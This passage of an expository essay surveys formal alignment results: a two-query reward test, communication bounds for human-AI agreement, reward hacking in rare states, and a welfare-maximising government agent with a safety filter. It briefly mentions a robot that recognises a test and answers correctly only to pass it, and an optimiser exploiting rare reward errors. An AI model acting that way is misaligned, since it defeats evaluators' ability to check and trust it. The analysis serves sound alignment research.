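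Suppose a spotless floor is worth 1, a dusty one 0.6 and a filthy one 0, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Then m is 0.05. On a dusty floor, the robot should refuse a 55% chance of a spotless floor and accept a 65% chance. If it does both, its own reward for a dusty floor is between 0.55 and 0.65. A robot that answers correctly in every state has a reward within m of the human's in each, so it misjudges the value of any policy by at most m/(1 − γ) = ε/2. At worst it overrates its own policy by ε/2 and underrates the best one by ε/2, so its policy is worth ε less to the human than the best one.

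The test needs only two queries partly because a single query returns an action for every state. In a world with a million states, the tester therefore gets about two million answers. Checking a reward still takes fewer queries than learning one. Amin and Singh's method for learning an unknown reward uses the same kind of query, but the number it needs grows with the logarithms of the number of states and of 1/ε.

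The test is also too strict in some ways and too loose in others. A robot that values a dusty floor at 0.7 and otherwise agrees with the owner fails, although it would never leave her more than 1 worse off. A robot with no preferences could give every right answer by luck and then do anything, so the theorem has to exclude it. The margin m shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the tester must know how far ahead the robot will plan. The robot must also pursue the same reward in the test as outside it. This assumption excludes a robot that recognises the test and gives the right answers only to pass.

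Gambles like these are a standard way of measuring utility. They rest on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, such as transitivity, acts as if it maximised expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves this theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also gives formal definitions of alignment and of safety constraints that limit catastrophic outcomes. A computer check would have caught a gap like the one with the coffee and tea, but it can't establish that a definition of catastrophe covers what people fear, or that a particular robot satisfies the axioms.

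### The price of agreeing on many objectives

In the two-world test, the tester already knows the human's reward. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) examines how much information people and AI systems must exchange when each starts with incomplete information.

There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Objective j is a function f_j that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior and its own partial information about the actual state. The agents exchange messages, update by Bayes' rule and stop when, for every objective j and every two agents i and k,

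P( |Eᵢ[f_j] − Eₖ[f_j]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

where Eᵢ[f_j] is the score that agent i expects. The model extends a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, who showed that people with a common prior can't knowingly disagree. Nayebi drops the common prior. Agreement in this sense doesn't make anyone right, since a person and an AI that share a mistake agree from the start.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, the number of bits needed to reach agreement grows at least as fast as M × N² × log(1/ε). An early version of the paper, from February 2025, gives an explicit bound of at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for each pair of agents and each objective. Roughly, one agent has to tell the other a number to within ε, and in the worst case the objectives have so little in common that agreeing on one doesn't help with the next.

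Take one person and one AI, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. Each objective then needs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

| Objectives | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27 |
| 1 million | 5.5 million (0.7 megabytes) |
| 2¹⁰⁰, one for each combination of 100 yes-or-no facts | 7 × 10³⁰ |

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should agree on a short list instead. Nayebi's own candidate for that list is the set of five reward components in the corrigible agent. But the bound is prohibitively large only in the last row. A million separate objectives would be a very detailed account of human values, and the bound for them is smaller than the file size of many photographs. Whether human values are closer to the second row or the third depends on how far they follow from shared principles. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it takes the number of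 objectives, M, as given.

Some readers have objected that large language models already receive far more information than this. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens of text gets about 10¹⁵ bits, more than it can store. If human values can be worked out from that text, people only need to supply a pointer to them. Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities that training must already have distinguished, so the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from.

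The reply is correct about the total, but the objection is that text people wrote for other reasons is much easier to get than answers from an overseer. If every bit were informative about values, 10¹⁵ bits would cover about 180 trillion objectives at 5.5 bits each. Only a small fraction are, and the calculation doesn't show that a model will act on what it has learned. Still, the bound by itself doesn't make the task look hopeless, although it would be hopeless for 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated objectives.

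Nayebi also proves that ideal agents can always reach agreement. If D is the largest number of states for any objective, the number of messages grows no faster than

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The guarantee is much worse for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi gives an example of two agents with a common prior, a single objective and a tolerance of ½, who must be hard to tell apart from ideal Bayesian reasoners. The upper bound on the number of computing steps has about 19 trillion digits. This bound is for one protocol, and another might be far faster.

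### Rare states and reward hacking

The number of states matters as well as the number of objectives, because it doubles with every yes-or-no fact that the world contains. Nayebi considers agents who first settle on a common prior in a particular way and change their beliefs only gradually with each bit. In the worst case they need at least on the order of

MN² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where D is now the smallest number of states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

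A second result concerns agents who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. Suppose two agents disagree only about a state with a probability of one in a million. A thousand samples have a 0.1% chance of including it, and the agents need about three million for a 95% chance. Nayebi lets the probability shrink as fast as e^(−D), so with only 100 states the agents need on the order of 10⁴³ samples. They need these samples to find the disagreement. Dν is close to zero in this case, so they have hardly anything to discuss once they have found it.

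Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because training will always miss some rare states where the reward is wrong. This claim is stronger than what the theorem proves. No agent in the theorem's model optimises a reward, and a mistake about a state that never occurs does no harm. The danger arises when an optimiser makes the rare state common, as the traffic policy did when it blocked the on-ramps. The theorem also covers only agents who sample at random, and only priors chosen to make sampling fail. An overseer who suspects a particular failure can ask about it directly, so Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the situations that matter most for safety, although such tests can only target dangers that somebody has thought of.

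### Why a few questions can be enough

Brown and colleagues' two-query result and Nayebi's exponential communication requirement are compatible because their models make different assumptions. In the two-world test, the human's reward is known and the robot is perfectly rational, so the tester only has to check a candidate, whereas Nayebi's agents have to find an answer that none of them starts with. The results also use different units, queries and bits, and a single query that returns a whole policy can return millions of bits.

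Most of the difference comes from how much structure the rewards or objectives have. If rewards are weighted sums of ten known features, ten numbers describe the robot's preferences completely, whether the world has a hundred states or 2¹⁰⁰. Likewise, if a million objectives followed from ten weights in a known way, the agents would only need to agree on those weights. Nayebi's worst case has no such structure. Real human values probably have some, but a test that assumes the wrong features could pass a robot that ignores something people care about.

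Neither model's count includes the time needed to compute a good policy, which is the main obstacle in assistance games.

### An agent that governs

Computation is also the main obstacle in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024), which models political decisions. The agent might, for example, set tax rates and public spending. Its reward at each step is social welfare, an average of everyone's utility in the resulting state of society. The average can be the ordinary mean or give more weight to people who are badly off. The paper's theorem excludes the extreme case in which only the worst-off person counts, because a poll could easily miss that person.

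A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, from any state, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists, given enough knowledge of people's utilities and of how society works.

People's utilities must be bounded and constant over time, and people must be able to judge whole states of society. Utilities must be comparable from person to person. If people can only rank the options, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out every acceptable way of combining the rankings. The ordinary mean requires a gain of one point to mean the same for everyone. Most other averages require statements such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice" to make sense.

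The agent also needs a world model, which predicts the effects of each action. If p is the true distribution over next states and q is the model's, then for every state and action

KL(p‖q) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

where ΔU is the range of possible utilities. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, so that total welfare runs from 0 to 10. To get within 1 of the best, the divergence must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. This means that the model's probability for any event is off by less than 0.025 percentage points. No economic forecast comes close to that.

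The policy used to prove the theorem plans by simulation. For each available action, it draws possible next states from the world model and asks a sample of citizens to rate them. It repeats this from each of those states, up to a chosen depth, and picks the action with the best estimated total. The number of simulated states does not depend on the size of the state space, which can be infinite, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the policy computable. But that number grows exponentially with the depth. For the numbers above, with two possible actions and δ = 0.05, their formulas require a depth of 64 steps and more than 10⁷⁰⁰ simulated states for each decision, even if the world model is perfect. In a country of ten million, over 99% of the population would have to give ratings.

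Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the policy is resource-intensive for small ε and doubt that such policies could be the main tool for social decisions. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that training on human feedback faces a related conflict, because no system trained this way can closely represent diverse values, remain tractable, and be robust to attacks and changed conditions all at once.

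Their more practical proposal is to use the same simulations as a filter on another agent, such as one built on a language model. The filter allows an action only if its estimated value is at least

γω + U_max + α

Here ω is the lowest acceptable future welfare, U_max is the highest possible utility and α allows for errors. Including U_max prevents an action from passing just because it makes people happy immediately. With probability at least 1 − δ, any action that passes leads to states from which the best policy could still achieve welfare of at least ω on average.

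The filter can be used with a world model of any quality, but a poor one makes it useless. If ω = 5 in the example, an action needs an estimated value of 5.5 before any allowance for error. If the model's probabilities may be off by one percentage point, the requirement rises to 7.5. With an error of 2.5 points, the requirement is 10.5, which is more than any action can be worth, so the agent does nothing. Even with a good model, the filter guarantees only that a good future remains possible under the best policy, and the agent may not know that policy.
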